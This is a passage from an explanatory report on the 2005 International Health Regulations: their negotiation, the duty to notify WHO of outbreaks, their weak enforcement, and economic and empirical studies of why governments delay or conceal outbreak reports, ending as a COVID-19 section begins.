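- Some states wanted the freedom to go beyond WHO's recommendations, and others feared a return to needless trade bans. As Khor (2005), in *WHA adopts landmark International Health Regulations*, describes the final text, states may take stricter measures if they have scientific grounds and no reasonably available alternative would restrict traffic less.
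- Developing countries did not want surveillance duties that they could not afford. They got the five-year grace period and possible extensions, but no guaranteed money.
- Federal states had trouble with the single national contact point, because their provinces or states ran much of public health. Whelan found that every federation seemed to be organised differently, yet one formula had to cover them all. The final text still requires a national contact point in each country. It allows reservations that are compatible with the purpose of the Regulations, which gave federal governments a way to protect their internal division of powers.

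During the final night, one delegation, which Whelan does not name, made clear that it would not join the consensus. The Assembly still adopted the Regulations unanimously on 23 May 2005. WHO's Director-General, Lee Jong-wook, said the long and difficult process had cost an estimated 10 million US dollars.

### China and Taiwan

China had good reason to want to look responsible, because blocking a rule about honest reporting would have revived the accusations of 2003. This motive is plausible, but neither Whelan nor Rushton documents it. China had also commented on the revision before SARS, so it was not taking part only to repair its reputation.

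China's public position was about sovereignty. Rushton reports that Sha Zukang, China's ambassador, reminded delegates at the opening of the February session that they were conducting "a negotiation among sovereign states". Sha said China could consider joining a consensus only if nothing in the Regulations harmed the sovereignty or territorial integrity of member states. The mention of territory pointed to Taiwan, which China claims and has long kept out of WHO.

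SARS had strengthened Taiwan's case. The island suffered one of the worst outbreaks, and China at first prevented WHO from sending staff there. When China relented, WHO made its first visit in 30 years. Taiwan asked to attend the talks in November and February, and WHO refused both times because China was opposed. Nicaragua proposed amendments that would have applied the Regulations to Taiwan, but Whelan's text did not include them. In May the Assembly rejected Taiwan's ninth application for observer status. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that the next day Taiwanese diplomats waited in a corridor of the United Nations building in Geneva while delegates discussed the Regulations in a closed meeting.

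The diplomats had put their hopes in the words "universal application". The final text sets a goal of applying the rules universally, to protect "all people of the world". Taiwan took this to mean that it could deal with WHO directly. China answered that the Regulations already covered Taiwan as part of China, and in the same month it signed a memorandum under which WHO must seek China's consent before contacting Taiwan. Both sides could read the wording their own way, so it did not settle the dispute. The World Medical Association (2005) called for Taiwan's inclusion that May, and reaffirmed its position in April 2026.

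### Whether blame entered the room

Whelan never mentions China in her account, but she recalls political issues "on the fringes of the negotiations" that were always present and that delegates seldom named. Taiwan was almost certainly one, and China's conduct in 2003 may have been another. She advised delegations to decide whether they had come to pursue quarrels they could not advance there or to deal with likely threats to health. The open disputes that she, Fidler and Rushton describe were about the powers and duties the new rules would create, not about who should answer for SARS.

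The negotiators did discuss the failure behind the accusations, but as a general question of what WHO should do when any government stays silent about an outbreak. The proposed answer predated SARS, so China could accept it without admitting that it was aimed at China.

Whelan thought agreement had depended on unusual conditions. Governments shared a sense of purpose and accepted that even the best national health system depended on systems elsewhere. They regarded WHO as a technical forum, away from "the usual glare of foreign policy". Diplomats based in Geneva built trust between delegations, and WHO supplied lawyers and scientists who wanted a strong text. Delegates also feared that if they missed the May Assembly, the revision would stall indefinitely. As the chair of a successful negotiation, Whelan may have seen more harmony than others did, but she did not expect it to be easy to repeat.

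She writes that states can unite against the fear of something unknown, but may find it harder to unite against "a real and present threat" that affects them unequally. When the talks opened, SARS was more like the first kind of threat. WHO had declared the epidemic contained sixteen months earlier, and no delegation could be sure that its own country would not have the next outbreak. Any government might one day need an early warning from a neighbour or come under suspicion itself.

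## The duty to notify under the 2005 Regulations

The new Regulations came into force on 15 June 2007. They replaced a short list of reportable diseases with a test that governments must apply to any dangerous health event in their territory. They also required governments to answer when WHO asked about an unreported event. The 2024 amendments kept both duties.

Article 1 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". It defines disease as any illness that could seriously harm people, whatever its origin. A chemical leak or a batch of contaminated food can therefore count as an event before anyone falls ill. Health officials have treated the melamine-tainted food exported in 2008 and the meltdown at a Japanese nuclear plant in 2011 as possible cases for notification.

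Governments must notify WHO of every event that "may constitute" a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Because of the word "may", a government has to report an event even if it only suspects an emergency. WHO's Director-General decides later whether the event is one.

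### How a report reaches WHO

Because a government can report only what its health service notices, Article 5 obliges every state to build the capacity to detect, assess and report events within five years, or nine with extensions. Under Annex 1, local health workers must be able to spot more illness or death than is normal for the place and season, and pass the information upwards immediately. National authorities must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

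Each state must also designate a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that gathers information from hospitals, ports and other government departments. David Heymann of WHO recalls in the Institute of Medicine's *Global Public Health Governance and the Revised International Health Regulations* (2010) that in March 2003, before these offices existed, WHO could alert every health ministry to SARS at the same moment only by issuing a press release. WHO issued another release on a Saturday and worried that ministries would miss it. In October 2008 Sudan reported Rift Valley fever, which exported livestock could have carried to Yemen and Saudi Arabia. WHO sent this information directly to the focal points in all countries.

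The system depends on routine upkeep. Article 4 requires states to keep their focal points' contact details current and confirm them every year, but only half of the focal points updated their details in 2023, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

Once national authorities assess an event and find that it meets the test, they have 24 hours to notify WHO. They must also report any health measures they have taken. A government that meets this deadline and the 48-hour limit for assessing urgent events will report an urgent event within three days of hearing about it.

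The 24-hour limit on notification is a direct duty under Article 6. The 48-hour limit on assessment appears only in Annex 1, which describes what a national health service must be able to do. A slow or reluctant government can therefore delay notification by drawing out its assessment, since the 24 hours begin only when the assessment ends. After COVID-19, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding the 48-hour limit to Article 6 (WHO, 2023). The amended article, as the Council of the European Union reproduces it, still has only the 24-hour limit.

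After the first report, the government must keep sending WHO timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information. Where possible, this includes laboratory results, the source of the risk, and the numbers of cases and deaths.

Early in an outbreak, officials may not know enough to complete the assessment. Article 8 allows a government to keep WHO informed even then, consult it about what to do and ask for help assessing the evidence. WHO must treat these communications as confidentially as a formal notification. But consultation is optional, so a government that is unsure can also wait without telling WHO.

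### The Annex 2 decision instrument

Annex 2 contains the test that governments must use. It begins with four diseases that a government must always notify, even if there is only one case:

- smallpox
- poliomyelitis caused by wild-type poliovirus
- human influenza caused by a new subtype
- SARS.

The drafters considered any case of these diseases unusual and potentially serious by definition. WHO's guidance on Annex 2, available from its regional office for the Americas, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), includes case definitions for all four so that officials in different countries count the same thing.

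A second group of diseases must always go through an assessment, but the government notifies WHO only if the result requires it. The group includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers (such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg), West Nile fever, and diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. The old rules required governments to report every first case of cholera, plague or yellow fever. The new rules are looser, so a country where cholera is common may no longer have to report a small, ordinary outbreak.

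Governments must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause. This is the most important change from the 1969 Regulations, because it covers diseases that nobody has yet identified.

The assessment consists of four questions, and Annex 2 gives examples to help officials answer them:

1. **Is the public health impact of the event serious?** Signs include an unusually large number of cases or deaths, failure of treatment, infections among health workers, and a need for outside help.
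2. **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** It is if the cause is unknown, if patients become sicker than doctors would expect, or if the disease is new to the area.
3. **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** Officials should look for links to similar events abroad and for anything that could carry the disease across a border, such as heavy international traffic.
4. **Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?** Relevant signs are restrictions after similar events in the past, a link to exported goods, and questions from foreign officials or journalists.

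If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise, it need not notify yet but should reassess the event as it learns more.

The risk of trade bans can discourage a government from reporting an outbreak, but under the fourth question a significant risk of them counts in favour of reporting. However, the government answers all four questions itself, and words such as "serious" and "significant" are vague enough to allow honest disagreement as well as a deliberately false "no".

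### When WHO hears from someone else

Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports from any other source without waiting for a notification, which gives a legal basis to a practice it had followed since 1997. These sources include other governments. A state that finds an imported or exported case pointing to a danger outside its own territory must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours. In March 2003, before this rule existed, Canada and Singapore told WHO about patients who had recently been in Hong Kong.

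Before WHO acts on an unofficial report, it must consult the government concerned and ask it to confirm or deny the report. Article 1 calls the government's answer "verification". Within 24 hours, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and must provide whatever information it has about the event.

WHO must tell the government what it has heard, and it may keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor in Jiang Yanyong's position would surely qualify, but someone deciding whether to contact WHO might not want to rely on an exception.

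Governments often reply late to WHO's verification requests. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) summarises WHO's figures for 2025, when WHO assessed 472 events and substantiated 396. WHO sent governments 255 verification requests, and they answered 61 per cent within 24 hours. They answered the other 100 or so late or not at all, and Ramakrishnan complains that WHO did not explain why or report what happened to those requests. Some of these governments may have been hiding something, and others may have had nobody on duty who knew the answer.

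If a government declines WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO may share its information with other states when the risk is great enough to justify this. WHO must take the government's views into account but does not need its consent.

Article 11 gives more protection to information that a government has supplied through notification or consultation. Unless the government agrees, WHO may not make this information generally available to other states until one of these conditions is met:

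- The Director-General has declared an emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the state cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods requires immediate international control measures.

These limits do not apply to what WHO learns from unofficial sources. A government therefore keeps more control over the information if it reports an outbreak than if it waits for WHO to find out, which gives it a modest reason to report.

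WHO shares this information with other governments in confidence, through a secure website. WHO may publish a government's information only if it has shared that information with other states, news of the event is already public, and people need an authoritative account.

### Declaring an emergency

Only the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Under Article 12, a Director-General who thinks one is under way first consults the state where the event began. If they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency, and the Director-General then decides. The state can argue its case but cannot veto the decision.

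The Director-General chooses the committee's members for each event from a standing roster of experts. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state.

By May 2026 WHO had declared nine such emergencies, beginning with the influenza pandemic of 2009. The ninth, for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, was the first that a Director-General had declared before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers, and WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) cites the second paragraph of Article 12 as the legal basis. Five days later, after the committee had met, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out temporary recommendations.

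The criteria leave room for judgement. In April 2019, during an earlier Ebola epidemic in the Congo, the committee advised against declaring an emergency because it saw "no added benefit", although added benefit is not one of the criteria in the Regulations. WHO declared an emergency three months later.

A declaration serves mainly as a warning. The temporary recommendations that follow are non-binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

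### Applying the test to Guangdong

SARS is now on the list of diseases that governments must always report, but a similar list would not have helped in January 2003, when the disease had no name and no case definition. Officials would have had to assess it as an event of unknown cause. The table applies the four questions to what officials knew on 27 January, when the experts sent their secret report to the provincial health bureau, and on 11 February, when the province held its press conference.

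| Question | 27 January 2003 | 11 February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Probably yes: a strange pneumonia had appeared in more than one city, and the national ministry had sent a team | Yes: 305 cases, five deaths and no effective drugs |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: experts suspected a virus but had not identified it | Yes: the cause was still unknown |
| Significant risk of international spread? | Arguable: the report did not describe the disease as highly contagious, but Guangdong borders Hong Kong and the New Year holiday was days away | Probably yes: the outbreak was much larger, and officials called its containment tentative |
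| Significant risk of restrictions? | Arguable: other countries had cut off trade and flights when India reported plague in 1994 | Probably yes: panic buying had begun, and a rumour of 100 deaths had reached WHO |

The answer to the second question was clearly yes in January, so a yes to any of the others would have been enough to require notification. The best reading is that the duty to notify would have arisen at the end of January. If the 48 hours ran from 27 January, when the ministry's experts had finished their report, the assessment would have been due on 29 January and the notification on 30 January. If they ran from about 30 January, when a senior provincial official first read the report, China would have had until 2 February to notify.

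WHO's chronology dates China's first official report to 11 February, which would have been nine to twelve days late. If Huang is right that the ministry contacted WHO around 7 February, the delay would have been a few days shorter. A timely notification would have come about three weeks before the sick doctor travelled to Hong Kong.

A government could still have defended its silence in January by pointing out that nobody had proved the disease was serious or likely to cross a border. By 11 February this defence was no longer plausible.

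The Regulations might have made more difference after that date. Once China had told WHO about the outbreak, Article 6 would have required it to keep sending timely and accurate details. In fact, WHO waited almost four weeks for the February figures. Hiding patients from WHO's inspectors in April would clearly have breached the same duty. WHO could also have sent Beijing the email about 100 deaths for verification and expected an answer the next day.

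### What the Regulations cannot compel

A government that breaks these rules faces no set penalty. WHO's Constitution allows the Assembly to suspend a member's voting rights if it fails to pay its dues or "in other exceptional circumstances", but the Regulations do not link that power to late notification or concealment. The nearest thing to a sanction is WHO's power to tell other states about an outbreak without the government's consent.

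WHO's inspectors have no right to enter a country. WHO must offer to collaborate on an assessment, which can include finding experts to support the national authorities on site, but the government may refuse. China kept WHO's team waiting in Beijing under the old rules, and the new rules would have let it do the same.

Under Article 56, states should first try to settle disputes by negotiation, mediation or similar means, and may then agree to refer them to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have accepted it, either in advance or for the particular dispute. Disputes between a state and WHO go to the Health Assembly, a political body. These provisions are weaker than those of 1969, under which a state could ultimately take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

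The protection for countries that report is just as hard to enforce. A state that restricts traffic more than WHO advises must explain its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot make it lift the restrictions. In August 2023, three months after the COVID-19 emergency ended, seven countries still required tests from all arriving passengers, and 28 required them from unvaccinated travellers. WHO monitored these measures and informed other states about them.

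Governments left out stronger powers for several reasons. The best documented is their concern for sovereignty, which had shaped the disputes over site visits and deliberate releases.

Penalties would also often have fallen on countries whose weak health services had simply missed an outbreak. And they would have given a government that had missed the deadline a new reason to keep hiding its outbreak. No negotiator is on record as making the second argument, but the behaviour of Chinese local officials after the dismissals of April 2003 supports it.

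The opt-out procedure also limited what drafters could ask for, because harsher rules would probably have led more states to reject the Regulations or enter reservations.

WHO hoped that concern for reputation would partly take the place of penalties in getting states to report outbreaks. According to Heymann, one aim of the revision was to make it the norm for states to respect a country that reports an outbreak. But he writes that use of the Regulations "is not automatic" and depends on the collective will of member states in each case.

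He gives the example of polio in northern Nigeria, where state governors suspended vaccination in 2003 because of rumours that the vaccine made girls sterile. The virus spread as far as Indonesia, and stopping it in reinfected African countries cost an estimated US$500 million in the first year. WHO and its partners responded with vaccine tests, World Health Assembly resolutions, talks with the governors and appeals to Islamic leaders. The suspension began before the 2005 Regulations, so it was not a failure of their reporting rules. But polio was still spreading from Nigeria in 2009, nearly two years after the Regulations took effect, and WHO was still relying on persuasion.

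### Samples, gene sequences and inquiries

The duty to notify WHO of an outbreak does not include a duty to hand over the virus. Articles 6 and 7 require governments to provide "public health information", and neither mentions biological samples. The disputed draft article on deliberate releases would have covered samples, but the duty kept in Article 7 covers only information. Article 46 requires states to make it easier to transport samples for verification and response, subject to national law, but does not oblige them to provide any.

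The difference became important in 2006, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 avian influenza with WHO. WHO's influenza network relied on national laboratories to send viruses to a few specialist centres, which studied them and helped decide what vaccines should contain. Indonesia claimed "viral sovereignty" over its samples and demanded a fair share of the benefits, such as vaccines, before it would release any more. Proposals to force it to share them under the new Regulations failed, according to the Institute of Medicine. From 2007, governments had to notify WHO of human H5N1 cases because the 2005 Regulations covered new influenza subtypes, but a government could report every case on time and still withhold the samples.

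Gene sequences are harder to classify. A sequence is information rather than material, so it could count as one of the laboratory results that Article 6 asks for. But the 2005 text does not mention sequences, and it requires laboratory results only "where possible". A government that sequences a new virus but delays releasing the result can argue that it has met its duty by reporting the cases. The delay may matter a great deal to other countries, because laboratories need the sequence to design tests and vaccines.

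The Regulations require even less about investigating how an outbreak began. A government must tell WHO what it knows about the source of the risk, where possible, and may not send information it knows to be false. It does not have to investigate the disease's origin, admit foreign investigators or hand over the raw data behind its conclusions. A government can therefore notify WHO of an outbreak promptly, refuse any outside inquiry into its cause, and still comply with Article 6.

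## Why governments stay silent even when the rules require a report

The 2005 Regulations widened the duty to report, but they set no penalty for failing to report and could not stop other countries from imposing trade bans on a country that did. Economists have worked out when a self-interested government would report under these conditions, and later researchers have tested parts of their answer on real outbreaks.

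### The reporting decision as a game

In a 2007 draft of their paper on reporting incentives, Laxminarayan and Malani describe a game between a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners, and WHO. The country first decides how much to spend on surveillance, which WHO may subsidise. If surveillance finds an outbreak, the country decides whether to report it. A country that reports gets medical assistance from WHO, which makes an epidemic less likely, but its trading partners cut back trade and travel. In the basic version of the game, a country that stays silent gets neither the help nor the restrictions.

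The country reports if

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

Here S is the loss from restrictions, and y is the harm that a full epidemic would do to the country's own people, measured on the same scale. The country does not count deaths abroad. The chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic is p(0) without assistance and p(c) with it. If assistance cuts this chance from 30 to 10 per cent and y is 50, reporting is worthwhile for the country only if S is no more than 10.

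Trading partners' promises of restraint do little to change this result. Partners choose their restrictions after they hear of the outbreak, when they most want to keep the disease out, so nobody has reason to believe them beforehand. Surveillance subsidies do not help much either, because the country has already spent the money by the time it decides whether to report.

Better diagnostic tests may lead to fewer reports. If trading partners trust a positive result more, they restrict trade more severely after a report. They also worry less about countries that report nothing, so silence becomes more attractive. Restrictions based on suspicion have the opposite effect, because a country that is already losing trade gives up less by reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) concludes that rumours and other informal surveillance are less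 likely to discourage disclosure, which supports the decision to let WHO use unofficial reports.

The basic game has no punishment for hiding an outbreak and lasts only one round, whereas real governments deal with one another for decades. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) extended the game to endless rounds and found that the country became more willing to report truthfully.

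### When silence is cheaper

A simple rule can add exposure and punishment to this trade-off. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A government reports if

T − A < q(T + P) + L

- T is the trade and travel loss that follows when other countries learn of the outbreak.
- A is the aid that the government receives if it reports.
- q is the chance that others discover the outbreak anyway.
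- P is the extra penalty for having hidden it.
- L is the harm from delay, as the disease spreads at home without outside help.

The left side is the cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of silence. L is 3 in every row of the table. In the first row, the expected cost of silence is 0.3 × (10 + 2) + 3 = 6.6.

| Situation | T | A | q | P | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
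|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure unlikely | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 6.6 | Silence |
| Exposure likely | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 9 | 10.2 | Report |
| Exposure likely, heavier trade loss | 16 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 15 | 13.8 | Silence |
| Exposure unlikely, heavier penalty | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 9.6 | Report |
| Exposure unlikely, more aid | 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 6 | 6.6 | Report |

With the numbers in the first row, the government should report once the chance of exposure passes one half. If the trade loss rises to 16, it should report only when that chance passes two thirds. If exposure is certain, the government loses T whether or not it reports, and reporting always leaves it with the smaller total loss.

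The rule treats a government as one person who suffers all the harm, which is often wrong. Patients suffer most of the harm from delay, while a mayor or health minister may worry more about losing office. An official can therefore have good personal reasons to hide an outbreak even when reporting it would be better for the country.

### Blame for hiding and blame for having the outbreak

Blame for hiding an outbreak adds to P and encourages reporting, but blame for having the outbreak works like a trade loss because it follows any report. Suppose the trade loss stays at 10 but other countries blame the government for the outbreak itself, adding a loss of 6. The result is the same as in the third row, and the government expects to lose less by staying silent even though exposure is likely.

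Governments stay silent because reporting an outbreak is certain to bring blame, while hiding it brings blame only if someone exposes it. Critics who condemn a country equally whether it reported or hid its outbreak therefore make hiding more attractive. To encourage honesty, they have to be noticeably easier on governments that report outbreaks than on those that hide them.

Even blame for hiding an outbreak can backfire once a government has missed its chance to report on time. With the heavy penalty of 12 and a 30 per cent chance of exposure, a prompt report would have meant a loss of 9. If a late confession brings the full penalty, the loss is 21, while continued silence has an expected loss of 9.6. A penalty large enough to bring a prompt report can therefore deter a late one, unless the government gets some credit for owning up.

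Officials inside a country also fear being blamed for the outbreak. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 56 people from 19 countries and territories who were in or trained by field epidemiology programmes, which teach health workers to investigate outbreaks. The researchers also interviewed 16 of them. Half the respondents said that a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, 43 per cent said the same of fear of punishment for reporting or blame for the outbreak, and 36 per cent said it of fear of economic damage.

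In interviews, one epidemiologist described investigating cholera in a municipality that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another described a province that blocked a hospital's report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because the head of the provincial hospital might get into trouble. Forty-five per cent of respondents thought that rewarding people who report would have a high impact, but only 20 per cent thought that punishing people who do not report would.

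The respondents were volunteers, and they mostly described how reports move from local offices to the national government. The questionnaire also combined fear of punishment and fear of blame in one question. Still, a national government cannot notify WHO of an outbreak that its own officials are afraid to report, and threatening those officials may make them more afraid.

### Mexico and H1N1 influenza, 2009

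The first full test of the 2005 Regulations came in April 2009, when Mexico and the United States quickly reported a new H1N1 influenza virus. The retrospective analysis *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* finds that faster testing of samples from California might have brought a global alert about a week earlier, around 18 April. By then the virus had spread throughout both countries, helped by Easter travel. It had appeared at the end of the normal flu season, when no single finding in either country looked exceptional.

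WHO advised governments not to restrict trade or travel, because restrictions would not stop the virus. According to *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016), 47 of WHO's 193 member states imposed them anyway. Mexico lost 2.3 billion US dollars in trade that spring. The restrictions were probably only part of the cause, since nervous customers also stayed away and the world economy was in recession.

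Most of the 47 states applied their restrictions to the United States, even though it could have retaliated. Worsnop argues that these governments wanted a visible barrier at the border to protect them from the charge of doing nothing. Democracies with weak health systems had the most to fear from public anger, and she found that they restricted trade or travel more often and more quickly than other states. The result held when she accounted for trade ties and exposure to the disease.

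If Worsnop is right, better scientific advice from WHO will not do much to reduce the harm countries face for reporting. The governments that ignored WHO in 2009 may have understood that their measures would not stop the virus. She describes the situation as a commitment problem. Every state benefits in the long run if others keep their borders open and outbreaks come to light early, but during an outbreak each government is tempted to close its own border, and a country deciding whether to report can anticipate this.

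Mexico's honesty is weaker evidence for the new rules than it first appears. Once American laboratories had confirmed the same virus, Mexico had almost no chance of keeping its outbreak secret, and a government in that position should report however much it expects to lose by doing so. A harder test of the rules would be a country that was the only one with an outbreak and had a fair chance of hiding it.

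The Regulations also govern only what states do, and private travellers can do as much damage by staying away. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, which also describes a steep fall in tourism across Africa after an Ebola epidemic, even in countries with no cases. Governments' travel responses still varied from country to country during the hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks of 2026, according to Piper, Lee and Nonis.

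### Meningitis in Africa

The best evidence that governments change their reporting when their incentives change comes from the period before the 2005 Regulations. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied reports of meningococcal meningitis, a dangerous bacterial infection, from 54 African countries. The old rules did not cover the disease, so countries had no duty under them to report it.

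In 1987 a large meningitis outbreak occurred during the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia then required all pilgrims to be vaccinated, but the vaccine cost 55 dollars, which many travellers from affected countries could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused mostly on travellers from places known to have meningitis, so an African government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

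The incentive changed after another large outbreak in 1996. WHO formed a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show weekly cases in a district had passed an epidemic threshold. A government now had to report cases to get the vaccine. The group has since supplied nearly 30 million doses.

Laxminarayan and colleagues measured yearly changes in the share of countries reporting any cases. After the Saudi requirement, an additional 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting each year, compared with the earlier trend. Once the vaccine was available, 6.2 per cent more countries reported each year. Measles reports from the same countries showed no similar pattern, so a general collapse and recovery of health services is unlikely to explain the changes.

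The countries that stopped reporting were also the ones that could most plausibly claim to have no cases. Reporting fell much less after 1988 in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of epidemics, than elsewhere. A country that normally had few cases could report none without attracting attention, but nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly did the same.

This statistical evidence suggests non-reporting but does not prove that any particular government hid an outbreak. The fall after 1988 is the weaker evidence, because reporting had peaked during the 1987 epidemic and would probably have dropped somewhat anyway. When the researchers used measles as the comparison, the estimated fall shrank from 5 to 3.4 percentage points a year and became less certain. The rise after 1996 is stronger evidence, because reports increased when a lull should have followed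 an epidemic. WHO introduced a standard reporting method at about the same time, but that should have increased reports most inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it.

### Indonesia and the H5N1 samples

Indonesia's dispute with WHO over avian influenza was also about what a country gets in return for cooperating. In 2006 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to a WHO network that, according to the Institute of Medicine, linked 127 national influenza centres to four laboratories. A country could send in the virus that companies would use to make a vaccine and still be unable to obtain that vaccine in a pandemic.

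Indonesia said publicly that it was withholding the samples and stated what it wanted in return, so it had no secret for others to expose. Fear of trade restrictions does not explain its conduct. In terms of the illustrative rule, Indonesia was trying to raise A, and it had leverage because other countries needed its viruses.

The African countries received vaccine under a standing arrangement that applied to any country with enough cases. WHO had no comparable arrangement for influenza samples, so Indonesia had to bargain during an outbreak. In 2010, David Heymann of WHO described the Regulations as still only a "potential framework" until the dispute was resolved.

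### Reporting under the threat of exposure

The 2005 Regulations did more to raise the chance that a concealed outbreak would be exposed than to reduce the harm a country suffers from reporting one, because WHO could now warn other states without the affected government's consent. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) tested whether this change led governments to report outbreaks more readily.

Ge expected the effect to be strongest in countries with weak ties to the United States and its allies. In Ge's model, powerful states hesitate to cut off a close partner because doing so would hurt them too, so they send aid instead. They are quicker to close their borders to an isolated country. Isolated governments therefore have the most reason to hide an outbreak, and they will report it only if they think WHO would expose it anyway.

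Ge measured reporting by counting notices in WHO's public bulletin, *Disease Outbreak News*, for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and measured each country's distance from the United States by its voting record at the United Nations General Assembly. From 2005, the number of notices rose more for countries that voted differently from the United States than for countries that voted with it. Ge found no such difference before 2005, and no similar pattern for distance from China or Russia.

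WHO writes the bulletin, so more notices could mean that WHO had become bolder rather than that governments had become more open. To address this, Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. It also held when Ge controlled for the number of outbreaks in an independent database. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, because the estimate from the most elaborate version of the analysis is more than four times larger than the estimate from the simplest.

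It is also hard to say what caused the change. Ge dates the reform from 2005, two years before it took legal effect, partly because governments had already learned from SARS that WHO might publish without their approval. That is reasonable, but it means the analysis cannot separate the effect of the new law from the effect of that lesson.

Ge's assumption about restrictions fits the COVID-19 pandemic, when travel bans were stricter between countries that were further apart politically, but it doesn't fit H1N1, when most of the restrictions Worsnop counted applied to the United States itself. Ge left H1N1 out of the main analysis because repeated updates on more than a hundred countries would have outweighed the data on other diseases.

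If the model is right, the reform got isolated countries to report outbreaks without making it safer for them to do so. When they report, they face heavy restrictions and get little help, while better-connected countries get a warning and lose little. This system can work as long as governments expect their outbreaks to be discovered anyway, but it gives isolated countries a strong reason to make outbreaks harder to discover.

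### How long reports take

Chan and colleagues (2010) studied 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to its discovery and 32 days to public news of it. These times improved by 7.3 and 6.2 per cent a year. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) used the same method and extended the data to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery was 20 days, but the median time to public news was still 32. Over the whole period, the times improved more slowly than in the first study, by 5.5 per cent a year for discovery and 2.5 per cent for public news.

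Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the new Regulations took effect. Afterwards, the rate at which people discovered outbreaks was 84 per cent higher. The rate at which outbreaks became public was only 18 per cent higher, an increase that could be due to chance. This would fit with governments having become better at finding outbreaks but not much more willing to talk about them.

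Even the faster discovery may have little to do with the Regulations' legal force. When Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other dates, the improvement was largest for June 2005, two years before the rules applied. Better internet access and the shock of SARS are at least as plausible explanations. Very long delays did become rarer after 2007. The average number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

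The least democratic quarter of countries discovered outbreaks after a median of 10 days, but the news took 32.5 days to come out. In the most democratic quarter, the figures were 17 and 23 days. The longer gap in the least democratic countries looks like reluctance to report, though the estimates are imprecise and the countries in between do not follow a clear pattern. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* offers some support. It links a country's civil liberties and level of development to the gap between WHO's reports and earlier ones on ProMED-mail, an informal network of disease experts.

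All these figures have serious limitations as measures of concealment. The researchers counted an outbreak as public as soon as anyone announced it, including a local doctor or a newspaper, so the dates do not show when a government told WHO. They also drew their sample from WHO's bulletin, so the sample would not include an outbreak that a government hid successfully.

Worsnop examined motive more directly in a 2019 article, *Concealing Disease*, which analysed how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness to report caused delays beyond any due to a lack of capacity. She concluded that better surveillance might not be enough, and that governments would also have to reduce the economic and political harm that follows a report. Laxminarayan and Malani had reached much the same view from theory.

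The harm from delayed reporting is hard to measure because the size of an outbreak affects how soon officials report it. Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation, and its partners examined 84 outbreaks in Uganda from 2017 to 2022 in *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025). Outbreaks that were detected slowly had more cases and deaths, but those that were reported slowly had fewer, probably because officials reported large outbreaks faster than small ones. A government that looked only at these figures could easily conclude that waiting to report does no harm.

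## COVID-19: whether China reported late, and the blame that followed

COVID-19 was a harder test of the 2005 Regulations than H1N1 influenza, because in December 2019 China was the only country known to have the disease and could have concealed it for some time. China first gave WHO information on 3 January 2020, four days after Wuhan's health authorities had alerted the city's hospitals and two days after WHO had first asked. In 2003 China had taken weeks to do the same. Its worse failures in 2020 came between 3 and 20 January, when officials were slow to share what they were learning and sometimes hid it.

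### How WHO learned of the outbreak

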